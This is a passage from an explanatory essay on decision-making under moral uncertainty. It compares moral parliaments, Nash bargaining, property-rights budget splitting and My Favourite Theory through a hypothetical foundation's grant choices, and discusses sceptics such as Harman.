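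| Spread total-welfare values | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Spread human-centred values | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| Spread suffering-focused values | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

Voters in ordinary elections can manipulate a Borda count by ranking their favourite's main rival last. Rethink Priorities quote MacAskill's reply that theories aren't agents and can't hide their rankings, so a person who misreported a theory's ranking would only be deceiving herself. But this kind of voting uses only rankings. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider it unsuitable for theories that also assign numerical values to options.

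Newberry and Ord suggest that the rival methods for handling moral uncertainty are parliaments with different rules. Following the most probable theory gives the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is a form of approval voting. MEC is range voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins. If the foundation's 100 delegates reported the scores in its table, reflection would get a total of 440, a hundred times its expected choiceworthiness.

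Newberry and Ord argue that even if a parliament can imitate every method, a common format makes the methods easier to compare and lets philosophers borrow results from political theory. They haven't proved which parliaments match which methods exactly. To get these matches, they ban strategic voting and deals between delegates, so negotiation is the distinctive part of their own proposal.

### Who sets the agenda

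Adding options can change which one wins, even when nobody would choose the added options. Suppose the foundation's staff propose two clumsier versions of the total-welfare campaign, each slightly worse than the original according to every theory. The total-welfare delegates rank both versions below the original but above reflection, while the other delegates rank them last. The original campaign's Borda score rises to 4.05 and reflection's to 4.0, so the campaign now wins. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, criticises the Borda rule for being sensitive to features of the decision situation, and recommends a method based on head-to-head comparisons instead.

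Newberry and Ord's delegates depend less on whoever drafts the list, because they could propose reflection themselves if the staff left it off. But negotiation can't help if there are only two possible options and nothing else to trade. In one LessWrong participant's example, the parliament faces a single choice and picks option A over B, even though A is vastly worse on one theory and only very slightly better on another, slightly more probable theory.

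In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves finds a similar problem in a version that replaces voting with formal bargaining. In one example, someone is 90 percent confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than abstaining, and 10 percent confident that it is seriously wrong. If eating meat and abstaining are the only options, how wrong eating meat might be does not affect the result. The stakes matter when there are many issues to settle, because each theory's delegates can then give way on the issues that are minor under that theory.

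Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested letting the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise, or adding dummy motions that the delegates mistake for real ones. Either repair would give a minority something to trade, but the parliament's decision on a real choice would then depend on which imaginary choices were considered alongside it.

### Decisions taken one after another

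A parliament's choices can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect.

A series of separate votes can produce an outcome that is worse according to every theory than rejecting every proposal. Suppose the same three parties vote on three grants, one at a time, and each grant scores +1 on two theories and −3 on the third, with a different theory losing each time. Every grant passes by two to one, but each theory's total is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so rejecting all three would have been better on every theory. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that such sequences are a problem for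 several methods that avoid comparing value across theories, including the Borda rule. If the scores share a scale, MEC rejects every grant, since each has an expected choiceworthiness of −1/3.

If the three grants had been on one agenda, the delegates could have traded votes and rejected them all. Newberry and Ord accept that voting on narrow questions risks such losses, but the only way to rule them out is to settle every choice in a person's life at once, which is hopelessly complicated. They also argue that a method can hardly avoid fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence dominates a decision because its stakes are enormous, without some inconsistency. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices. A foundation can reduce these losses by considering a year's grants together.

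The foundation should be more careful with votes that change who sits in later parliaments. Suppose the total-welfare and human-centred parties, with 90 votes against 10, could permanently remove the suffering-focused theory from the foundation's charter. The LessWrong participants raised this problem by imagining an AI system, built on several sets of values, that was designing its successor. Delegates for the values that the successor would keep had a reason to vote to exclude the rest. One reply was that delegates who didn't yet know which exclusions would come to a vote might agree to oppose them all. A party that expected to be the first to exclude a rival might still refuse to agree.

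### How many parties there are

A method that follows the most probable theory gives different answers depending on how finely a person divides her theories. A person with 90 percent credence in utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism would follow egoism if she split utilitarianism into ten equally plausible versions, at 9 percent each. Newberry and Ord say that their parliament avoids this problem because delegates vote as individuals. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same power whether they form one party or ten, provided they all agree on the choice at hand.

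To see why that proviso is important, suppose reflection isn't available and the foundation's total-welfare theory comes in two versions, with a credence of 0.25 each. Each version values its own campaign at 10 and the other's at 9.9. With these figures, no deal beats the lottery for every party. The two versions' delegates also have no reason to unite behind one campaign, because they believe their campaigns already have a combined 50 percent chance of winning, and whichever side gave way would lose slightly. The votes are 25, 25, 40 and 10, so the foundation spreads human-centred values. If the total-welfare delegates had agreed on a single campaign, they would have won with 50.

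This failure occurs because the delegates don't know that the option with the most votes will win. If they knew, the two total-welfare groups would unite, but a group with a majority would also stop compromising. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested eliminating options one at a time, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds. This would probably reunite the total-welfare vote, but it would require a more elaborate deception.

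### Whether the delegates would trade, and on what terms

Delegates have to compare lotteries when they negotiate, and some theories may not give them a way to do so. The human-centred delegates accept reflection because a guaranteed 4 is better than a lottery worth 0.6. If their theory only ranked the options, they would know that reflection was second best, but not whether getting it for certain was better than a 40 percent chance of their favourite. Delegates for Kant's ethics would have the same problem if it only ranks acts. Most deals in the parliament therefore require each theory to have its own scale, even though the parliament doesn't need a common scale across theories.

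Kantian delegates might also refuse some trades on principle. Someone who thinks that lying is always forbidden won't lie even to prevent ten later lies, so no offer of votes on other motions would persuade her delegates to support a deceptive campaign. The LessWrong participants proposed two ways to represent such a theory. Its delegates could always vote for the one right option and never bargain, in which case they would decide every motion once they held more than half the seats. Or they could score whole packages of decisions, giving 1 to a package with no forbidden act and 0 to any other. They would then trade freely on motions that involved no forbidden act.

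Newberry and Ord expect delegates to support a lesser wrong if it prevents a greater one. Many theories with strict rules allow this, but a theory that forbids any part in wrongdoing might not.

Even when everyone is willing to trade, several deals may benefit everyone. Suppose the total-welfare theory had 80 seats, the human-centred theory 16 and the suffering-focused theory 4. The lottery over their favourites would be worth 6.88, −3.36 and −1.52 to them respectively. The delegates could give 60 votes to reflection and 40 to the total-welfare campaign, for scores of 7, 0 and 1. They could also give 40 to reflection and 60 to the campaign, for scores of 8, −2 and 0. All three parties prefer either deal to the lottery, but the foundation funds reflection under the first and the total-welfare campaign under the second.

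Newberry and Ord give no rule for choosing between possible deals. They concede that fully specifying a moral parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government, though they see this as a challenge rather than a refutation. Economists have studied this choice for decades, and Greaves replaces the vote with one of their standard answers, the Nash bargaining solution.

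## Bargaining between theories and dividing the budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use negotiation without a vote. In their model, each moral theory has a representative who cares only about how an outcome scores on that theory. The representatives choose among the options and mixtures of them, such as lotteries. Credences act as bargaining weights, so representatives of more probable theories have more bargaining power. The model also requires a disagreement point, *d*, which is what happens if the representatives don't agree.

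A theory's gain from option *a* is the option's score minus the disagreement point's score: *Gᵢ* = CW*ᵢ*(*a*) − CW*ᵢ*(*d*). The representatives reject any option with a negative gain on any theory. From the rest they pick the one with the highest Nash product, which multiplies the gains together after raising each to the power of its theory's credence:

N(*a*) = *G*₁^*p*₁ × *G*₂^*p*₂ × … × *Gₙ*^*pₙ*

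The winner is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. It can settle the choice that the foundation's parliament left open when the theories had 80, 16 and 4 seats. If the lottery over favourites is the disagreement point, the deal with 60 votes for reflection gives the theories gains of 0.12, 3.36 and 2.52, and its Nash product is about 0.23. The deal with 60 votes for the total-welfare campaign gives them gains of 1.12, 1.36 and 1.52, and its product is about 1.17. The second deal has the higher product because the theory with 80 percent of the weight gains almost nothing from the first.

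Nash proved that, for bargainers of equal weight, this product is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out:

- Rescaling one bargainer's scores doesn't change the result.
- No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the others.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
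- Removing a losing option doesn't change the result.

The weighted version drops the third condition, since credences are usually unequal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the fourth is also questionable, because a bargainer whose favourite option is removed from the list might reasonably have to settle for less.

The method needs no common scale because of the first condition. Suppose the foundation again multiplies all its human-centred scores by five, which earlier changed MEC's choice of campaign. Every human-centred gain becomes five times as large. The Nash product raises that gain to the power of 0.4, so every option's product grows by the same factor, 5^0.4 or about 1.9, and the same option stays ahead. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores doesn't change the result either, because subtracting the disagreement score cancels the constant.

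Dividing a theory into identical versions also makes no difference, because *x*^0.25 × *x*^0.25 = *x*^0.5. The model therefore avoids the vote-splitting that took away the total-welfare delegates' majority in the parliament.

In the worked example, suppose the disagreement point is doing nothing, so that the gains are the scores in the table. Each of the three campaigns is a loss on two theories, so none is acceptable on its own. Reflection has a Nash product of 5^0.5 × 4^0.4 × 3^0.1, or about 4.35, and no mixture does better. If the foundation moved a tenth of its budget from reflection to the total-welfare campaign, the scores would become 5.5, 3 and 2.5, and the product would fall to 3.99. Reflection stops being the best option under MEC once its scores fall below about 55 percent of those in the table, but under the Nash solution it gets the whole budget until they fall below a third.

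### When the only options are opposed campaigns

Suppose reflection isn't available, the foundation can divide its money among the three campaigns in any proportions, and each campaign's effects are proportional to the money it receives. Under MEC, the foundation gives everything to the total-welfare campaign, which has the highest expected choiceworthiness of the three, at 2.4.

To find the Nash solution, notice that each campaign's scores on the three theories happen to add up to 2. However the foundation divides its money, the three gains will add up to 2 as well, and the weighted product is highest when each theory's part of that total matches its credence. The gains are then 1, 0.8 and 0.2. (Adding the columns is only a shortcut. Rescaling one of them would spoil the arithmetic but leave the division of the money unchanged.)

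| Method | Total-welfare campaign | Human-centred campaign | Suffering-focused campaign | Scores on the three theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10, −6, −2 |
| Nash, starting from doing nothing | 41.5% | 40.2% | 18.3% | 1, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Split by credence | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.2, 0.6, −0.8 |

The Nash gains are small because most of the money goes to undoing the effects of the rest. On the total-welfare theory, spending on total-welfare values adds about 4.15, but the other two campaigns subtract 2.41 and 0.73. The package's expected choiceworthiness is 0.84, about a third of what MEC achieves. If the foundation trusts its common scale, that is a large loss to accept in order to give every theory something.

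A theory with 10 percent credence gets 18.3 percent of the budget because the other two campaigns lower that theory's score. A sixth of the budget must go to the suffering-focused campaign just to bring the score back to zero.

### Where the bargaining starts

That sixth doesn't depend on the foundation's credence in the theory, as long as the credence is above zero. If the foundation had 0.1 percent credence in the suffering-focused theory, that theory's campaign would still receive 16.7 percent of the budget. At zero credence it would receive nothing. Starting from inaction gives every theory, however improbable, a veto over anything it ranks below inaction. The foundation could ignore theories below some credence threshold, but then a sixth of its budget would depend on where it set the threshold.

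The bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore propose choosing a disagreement point by whether it leads to sensible results. They consider doing nothing, the lottery over the theories' favourite options that the parliament's delegates expected, and the "anti-utopia" point. This last is an imaginary outcome that each theory scores as low as the available option it ranks worst.

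All three starting points lead to reflection when it is on the list, but to different budgets when it is not. The lottery over favourites gives the same scores as a split by credence. No division of the money can raise one theory's score from there without lowering another's, so bargaining leaves the scores unchanged. Starting from the anti-utopia point, where the scores are −6, −6 and −2, the campaigns get 48.3, 38.3 and 13.3 percent of the budget, for scores of 2, 0.4 and −0.4. A foundation that picks a starting point is already favouring some theory, because the total-welfare representative would want to start from the lottery and the other two from doing nothing.

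Another problem with the anti-utopia point is that adding a hopeless option can shift it. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah has four grant applications: cash transfers to poor communities, vegan leafleting, local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans, and a badly designed experiment on rats. They score 10, 20, 15 and −50 on a theory that counts all sentient animals, and 10, 0, 9 and 0 on one that counts only humans. Suppose Abdullah's credence is evenly divided between the theories. Without the rat experiment, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution is disease eradication. With it, the first theory's worst score drops to −50. Cash transfers and disease eradication are then almost equally far above that theory's worst score, so the humans-only theory's slight preference for cash transfers is enough to make them the Nash solution. Greaves and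 Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst scores only among options that no other option beats on every theory.

Greaves raises another difficulty, which no choice of starting point removes. A theory that values every outcome equally gains nothing from any option, so every Nash product is zero and the method provides almost no guidance. It seems fair to leave such a theory out of the product. But a theory that is almost indifferent keeps its full weight, because scaling all of a theory's scores up or down doesn't change the result. If the differences between the foundation's options on the human-centred theory were a millionth of those in the table, that theory would have just as much influence.

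### Theories as owners of the budget

Some philanthropists already divide their money between moral outlooks. Open Philanthropy, which gives away much of the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, adopted a policy it called worldview diversification. The policy is to put resources behind each worldview, or set of moral and factual assumptions, that seems plausible. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that philosophers had hardly examined the practice, even though it influences where billions of dollars go.

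Lloyd defends something like it in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* by modelling each theory as the owner of a share of the decision maker's resources equal to its credence. Owners can spend their shares as they like or trade with one another. Plant (2022) independently proposed much the same idea in *Wheeling and dealing*, calling it internal bargaining, and Lloyd and Plant later developed it with Kaczmarek.

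Lloyd's main example is an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Suppose that on each theory a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other. A dollar for health then has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and a dollar for climate has 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, so under MEC she gives everything to health. If each theory instead owns a share of the money proportional to her credence in it, she gives 60 percent to health and 40 percent to climate. Many people find this split more natural.

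MEC can recommend a split when returns diminish, because the first million dollars may do more good at a charity than the tenth. Plant points out that this reason has nothing to do with moral doubt, because it would apply equally to a donor who was certain of one theory. Diminishing returns also produce a 60–40 split only by coincidence.

Nash bargaining comes closer, giving the same 60–40 split if both theories count every extra dollar equally, but not if one of them is cautious about risk. In Lloyd's illustration, the health theory's score is the square root of the share of money that health receives, and the disagreement point is a lottery that gives the entire budget to health with a 60 percent chance and to climate with a 40 percent chance. The health representative would accept a certain 36 percent of the money instead of the lottery, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. This weakens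 her bargaining position, so health gets only half of the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's caution should reduce its favourite charity's share by a sixth. If the theory instead owned 60 percent of the budget from the start, it could keep that share.

Ownership also limits how much strict theories can demand. On Plant's account, someone with 10 percent credence in Peter Singer's view of giving would hand 10 percent of her resources to a Singerian owner, who would give them all away. An owner with ordinary views about charity would give away a little of the rest.

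Some choices can't be divided into shares. The foundation can't publish 40 percent of a textbook, for example. For such choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each owner a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to her theory's credence, and letting the owners trade before the draw. They apply this to a case in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would stop it from killing two people. A person with 10 percent credence that pushing him is right would have a 10 percent chance of doing so. The three disagree about whether that is plausible. Their alternative, like Newberry and Ord's, is to only imagine the draw and choose the option most likely to win it, in which case the person wouldn't push the man.

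Splitting by credence also makes moral research look pointless. The research described earlier would move the foundation's credence in the total-welfare theory to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances, so the owners' average shares afterwards would still be 50, 40 and 10 percent. If the opposed campaigns are the only options, no owner's expected score changes, and nobody would pay for the research. Under MEC, the research was worth 1.52 even with reflection available. Lloyd claims that the property-rights theory can give moral research a value by letting the owners' beliefs differ in one respect from the decision maker's. For instance, an owner who is certain that her own theory is true might expect good research to favour it, and all three might then contribute. However, the research would then have value only because at least two of the three owners were wrong about what it would find.

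### Campaigns that undo one another

Soup kitchens don't interfere with deworming programmes, so a donor who funds both achieves some of what each theory recommends. Proportional splitting looks much worse when one gift undoes the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create anyone. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or a charity that supplies bed nets against malaria.

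| Use of Jane's whole budget | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception | −10 | 10 |
| Bed nets | 3 | 3 |

If each owner spends her half on her favourite programme, the effects cancel and both theories score 0, the same as if Jane had spent nothing. Neither owner can raise her theory's score on her own. The utilitarian owner's half is worth 5 if she spends it on fertility and 1.5 if she spends it on bed nets, whatever the other owner does, and the anti-natalist is in the same position. But if they sign a contract to spend everything on bed nets, both theories score 3.

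In this version of the theory, the credence split is the disagreement point, and the owners use the Nash product to choose between contracts. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the exponents because credence has already determined how much each owner starts with. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for bed nets and 0 for the credence split.

Plant doubts that a much richer owner would always agree to such a trade. An owner with £1,000 might let a rival with £1 undo a little of her work rather than give up her favourite programme. But she doesn't have to give it up, because if each of them moves just £1 to the third option, both gain and her other £999 still goes where she wants it. When money is divisible and opposed gifts cancel exactly, some worthwhile trade always exists as long as a third use has some value under both theories.

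Contested value changes are likely to resemble Jane's case, since a campaign that wins people over to one view of what matters often draws them away from another. The foundation's campaigns only partly undo one another. If reflection isn't an option, no trade helps all three owners, so they spend their shares separately. On the suffering-focused owner's theory, her 10 percent of the budget produces a gain of 1.0 and the other 90 percent a loss of 1.8, so she would rather the foundation had closed. If reflection is an option, all three would pool their money to fund it, for the same reason that the parliament's delegates agreed to vote for it.

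The owners could also agree to change their campaigns. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each promises not to attack the others' values, and every campaign then scores 8 on its own theory and −1 on each of the others. Splitting the budget by credence would score 3.5, 2.6 and −0.1 on the three theories. All three scores are higher than before, even though each campaign scores lower on its own theory, because less of the money is spent on campaigns that cancel each other out.

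### One decision or all of them together

Bargaining between theories works best when there is plenty to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to preventing human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. In the table, the utilitarian score comes first.

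| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices separately, neither representative has anything to offer the other, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each choice, including whether to kill. This gives both theories an expected score of 0. If she takes the choices together, each representative can concede the issue that matters less under its theory. Jenny then lets the two die and funds the extinction-risk work, which scores 9 on both theories.

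Deciding the issues together clearly gives a better answer, but nobody can combine all the choices of a lifetime. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore argue that a usable method must give roughly the same advice about a small decision whether it is considered alone or as part of a larger one. Nash bargaining fails this test, but maximizing expected choiceworthiness passes it if the theories agree that the issues are separable, because choosing the best option on each issue then produces the best package.

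Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the boundary can be drawn in a principled way, by counting as a person's options only the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should, but she can't decide on every act for the rest of her life. They add that MEC has a similar problem when it has to construct its common scale from the theories' own scores. Plant is less troubled, because planning a life is already complicated even without moral doubts.

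Lloyd's example of Kathleen, who is choosing both a career and where to donate, shows why a wider bargain can be attractive. One of her theories favours more climate research by people with her abilities, and the other favours more money for global health. If the bargain covers both her career and her donations, the theories' owners can trade hours for money. She then spends more of her working life on climate research and gives all her donations to health. But if research is only possible as a full-time career, the climate owner may not have enough money to buy all the hours it requires. Kathleen might then work in software throughout and split her donations by her credence in each theory.

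The boundary that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose depends on the decision maker's abilities. A foundation whose board can commit to a ten-year plan may fund different things from one that can only settle this year's budget, even if both have the same credences and face the same opportunities. That seems tolerable for trades that need a long commitment, but it is harder to accept when the shorter plan leads to a coin toss over a grave wrong.

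### Coin tosses and the comparison with MEC

Maximizing the Nash product also maximizes the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm rises more slowly as a gain gets larger, so a loss on a theory that is doing badly matters more than an equal gain on a theory that is doing well. This makes the method risk-averse about which theory is correct, but not about the facts.

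Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two options and an unknown fact that is equally likely to be true or false. Option A scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second if the fact is true, and the reverse if it is false. Option B scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second either way. If the two theories have equal credence and share a scale, MEC rates both options at 1.5. Measured from zero, the Nash product is 1.5 for option A and only about 1.41 for option B, because B gives the second theory the lower score either way.

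The formula therefore gives a divided budget the same score as a lottery for the whole of it. Without reflection, the foundation could give its three campaigns 41.5, 40.2 and 18.3 percent of the money, or give everything to one campaign chosen at random with those probabilities. The expected scores are the same on every theory, so the Nash product is the same too. People who want to split their donations would rarely be just as happy with a lottery, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining doesn't really capture what attracts them to splitting. Lloyd isn't sure that he finds the lottery objectionable.

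Greaves also argues that the urge to split is just as strong when a donor's doubts are about facts, where Nash bargaining doesn't support splitting. Lloyd concedes that the urge can mislead investors. Savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, and those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. He reports that his intuition about charity survives reflection, while the one about investments doesn't. His intuition is weak evidence for a rule about how to spend billions, but another argument for bargaining is that it avoids comparing values across theories.

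In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of the lottery problem and the dependence on how widely a decision is drawn. In the version published in 2024, they leave open which of the two is better. They compare bargaining with MEC that uses a structural common scale, which is based on a feature of each theory's own scores, such as how widely they spread across the options. Like bargaining, this kind of MEC doesn't need an independent way to compare a 10 in one column with a 10 in another, so bargaining has no advantage over it in this respect.

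## Following one theory, or refusing to hedge

The simplest way to handle moral uncertainty is to act on the most credible theory and ignore the others. This rule, called My Favourite Theory, allows any option that theory permits. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014.

In the worked example, a foundation following the rule would spread total-welfare values, although half of its credence is in theories that count this as a loss. It would do the same if the losses were a thousand times larger.

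Gustafsson points out that calling this reckless assumes a common scale across theories. If there isn't one, the rule can't be faulted for ignoring larger stakes on other theories. The rule also works for theories that only rank options or forbid some of them. And it fits how many people already behave, since they think of themselves as Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

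The rule also has an advantage over a similar one, My Favourite Option, which tells people to do whatever is most likely to be right. In the parliament's cycle, two of three equally credible theories prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Someone who follows My Favourite Option and has B would pay a small fee to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. She would end up with B again, three fees poorer. Philosophers call this series of trades a value pump. It can't happen to someone who follows a single theory with a consistent ranking.

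### Dividing the favourite

Dividing the most probable theory into versions can leave a different theory as the most probable, as the earlier example of utilitarianism and egoism showed. If the foundation split its total-welfare theory into two equally credible versions that differed only about how much insects matter, it would switch to spreading human-centred values.

Dividing the theories further could give even stranger results. Suppose the total-welfare theory has six equally credible versions and the human-centred theory has five. None of these versions has a credence above 0.084, so the suffering-focused theory wins with 0.1, and the foundation funds a campaign that counts as a loss on theories with a combined credence of 0.9. A theory could lose influence simply because philosophers had worked out more versions of it.

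Gustafsson and Torpman suggest counting two versions as the same theory only if the person is certain she will never face a choice where they imply different actions. The two total-welfare versions fail this test if the foundation might ever receive a grant application about insects, even if they imply the same conclusions about every project it is considering now.

MacAskill's counterexample is a person who is almost certain that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off (prioritarianism), but who doesn't know how much more. She divides her credence among so many versions of prioritarianism that utilitarianism, which she doubts, has more credence than any one of them. She therefore has to follow utilitarianism, even if every version of prioritarianism recommends the same alternative.

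Gustafsson replies that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. If the idea is that the prioritarian act is more likely to be right, the objection relies on My Favourite Option and is open to the same value pump. If the idea is that the prioritarian versions belong together, there must be a better way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. The reply is fair, but the foundation can't use My Favourite Theory until somebody explains how to count theories better.

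### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson later found a more serious problem with the rule he had defended. It arises when people expect their credences to change.

Suppose a foundation divides its credence equally between the total-welfare and human-centred theories. A philosopher is about to publish a strong new argument for one of them, but the foundation doesn't know which. Whichever theory the argument supports will rise to a credence of 0.6. The foundation will then choose between a bold campaign for that theory and a safe project. The story about the foundation is invented, but the scores are Gustafsson's:

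| Option | Total-welfare | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Bold campaign, if the argument supports the total-welfare theory | 5 | 1 |
| Bold campaign, if the argument supports the human-centred theory | 1 | 5 |
| Safe project, in either case | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the foundation runs the bold campaign whatever the argument turns out to be, because the campaign scores 5 on the new favourite and the safe project scores 4.

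The foundation can also assess that plan before the argument appears. If the total-welfare theory is true, the probability that the argument supports it is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6, by Bayes' theorem. The bold plan's expected score on that theory is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe project scores 4. The figures for the human-centred theory are the same. The foundation can therefore see in advance that My Favourite Theory commits it to a plan with a lower expected score on both theories than always choosing the safe project. Each expectation assumes that one particular theory is true, so this reasoning doesn't compare value across theories.

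The bold plan scores one point more than the safe plan when the new argument supports the true theory, and three points less when it supports the false one. With these scores, the bold plan is worse in expectation on both theories if the argument shifts the foundation's credences by less than 0.25.

In Gustafsson's second case, a chance event determines which theory's campaign is available, which avoids the possibly contrived assumption that this depends on what the philosopher publishes. The campaign scores 7 on its own theory and 1 on the other, and the safe project scores 6 on both. A foundation that funds the campaign only when it matches the current favourite theory can expect 5.3 on each theory, again with a shift of 0.1. Always funding the safe project would have given it 6 on each.

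The same problem affects My Favourite Option, the Borda count and variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance before averaging them. With only two options and two theories that disagree, all three methods choose the option that the more credible theory recommends.

The foundation could try to avoid the problem by settling on a plan in advance and sticking to it, since neither theory recommends the bold plan beforehand. On the total-welfare theory, for example, the best plan is to run the campaign only if the new argument supports that theory. But to stick to its plan, the foundation would have to ignore the argument after reading it. Gustafsson also sees no reason why a plan's expected score at one past moment should determine what to do later.

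MEC avoids the problem if the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. At a rate of one to one, the foundation always chooses the safe project. If one unit on the total-welfare theory counted as much as ten on the human-centred theory, the foundation would run the bold campaign only when the argument supported the total-welfare theory. That plan has an expected score of 4.6 on the total-welfare theory and 2.8 on the human-centred one, so it beats the safe plan on one of them. Gustafsson still thinks comparisons between theories are probably arbitrary, but concludes that MEC might be the best approach.

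His argument matters most to funders who expect to change their minds, such as a foundation that pays for moral research or hopes its own staff will take part in the open reflection it supports.

### Whether moral doubt should count at all

Some philosophers think the search for a method for handling moral uncertainty is a mistake. *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) argues that people should usually follow the true moral theory, whatever their moral doubts.

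One of her examples is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob is 90 percent sure that he ought to keep the promise, but after listening to a conservative speaker, he has 10 percent credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, weighing the stakes implies that he should refuse. Harman thinks he should teach her anyway. He knows that refusing would mean treating Sue worse than her brother because she is a woman, and she could reasonably resent him for it even if she knew he was only being cautious.

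Harman's main argument is about blame. Anne unknowingly poisons her dying husband with what she has every reason to think is a cure, so she isn't to blame. Max works for a mafia family and is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. If people should act on their moral credences, Max does what he should by killing them, and Harman infers that he would be blameless too. She finds that absurd because, unlike Anne, he knows what he is doing. She accepts that many philosophers would dispute this verdict.

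Weatherson, another sceptic, argues in Harman's summary that hedging makes a fetish of morality, because a good person cares about her friends and people in need rather than about doing whatever turns out to be right. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Brian Hedden argues that the reasons for wanting a theory of choice under factual doubt don't carry over to moral doubt. Someone may have no way to discover whether some pills are painkillers or rat poison, he argues, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle. But access in principle doesn't help a funder who must decide before working out the moral truth, just as it doesn't help someone who must bet on the thousandth digit of π before calculating it.

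Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that, on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty produces pathological results. This formal objection doesn't depend on any view about blame. If he is right, replacing MEC with another method won't avoid pathological results.

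On Harman's view, if one of the foundation's three theories is true, the foundation should fund that theory's campaign, which scores highest on that theory. It should never fund reflection, which is second best on all three. The foundation's 0.5 credence in the total-welfare theory gives it no special reason to choose that theory's campaign, so Harman's view does not support My Favourite Theory.

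The main reply to the sceptics starts from weakness of will. Someone who believes she ought to keep a promise, but breaks it because she is tempted, acts irrationally whether or not her belief is true. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, builds on this idea, arguing that what is rational for people to do follows from their beliefs about what is objectively worth choosing, whatever they want. The foundation believes that each of its theories might be true, so it would be odd if rationality required it to choose as though it had no such beliefs. Extending the argument from firm to partial belief still needs support, most naturally from the analogy with factual doubt.

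If hedging is about rationality, Max's case is less of a problem, because he can be rational, given what he believes, and still deserve blame for murder. MacAskill and colleagues present MEC as a theory of what is rational for a morally conscientious person, so they don't have to excuse him. By the same reasoning, though, a foundation could follow MEC perfectly and still be to blame for spreading bad values.

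Andrew Sepielli's reply to Harman, *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, defends the relevance of moral doubt by turning to epistemic questions. If what counts is how well the evidence supports a moral view, rather than how sure a person is of it, Max's certainty doesn't justify anything by itself. Harman would probably not be persuaded, because she holds that ethics is hard and that a version of Max could have thought about it as much as most people do, taken the opposing arguments seriously and still got it wrong.

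The dispute remains open, partly because the two sides often answer different questions. A funder who asks whether people will later blame her has good reason to take Harman's view seriously. If she asks how to choose this year's grants given what she believes, Harman's answer is to do what the true theory recommends, but she can't follow that advice until she knows which theory is true. That is a reason to keep looking for a method of choosing under moral uncertainty, though it doesn't prove that a correct one exists.

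### Scoring options by what a person would want

Tarsney bases rational choice on beliefs about value and leaves desires out. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks that leaving them out is the mistake behind several of MEC's problems. Decision theory usually describes how people can best pursue what they want, but MEC takes its figures directly from moral theories. Makins keeps the formula and replaces the figures:

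ED(*a*) = *p*₁ × *d*(*a* | *T*₁) + *p*₂ × *d*(*a* | *T*₂) + … + *pₙ* × *d*(*a* | *Tₙ*)

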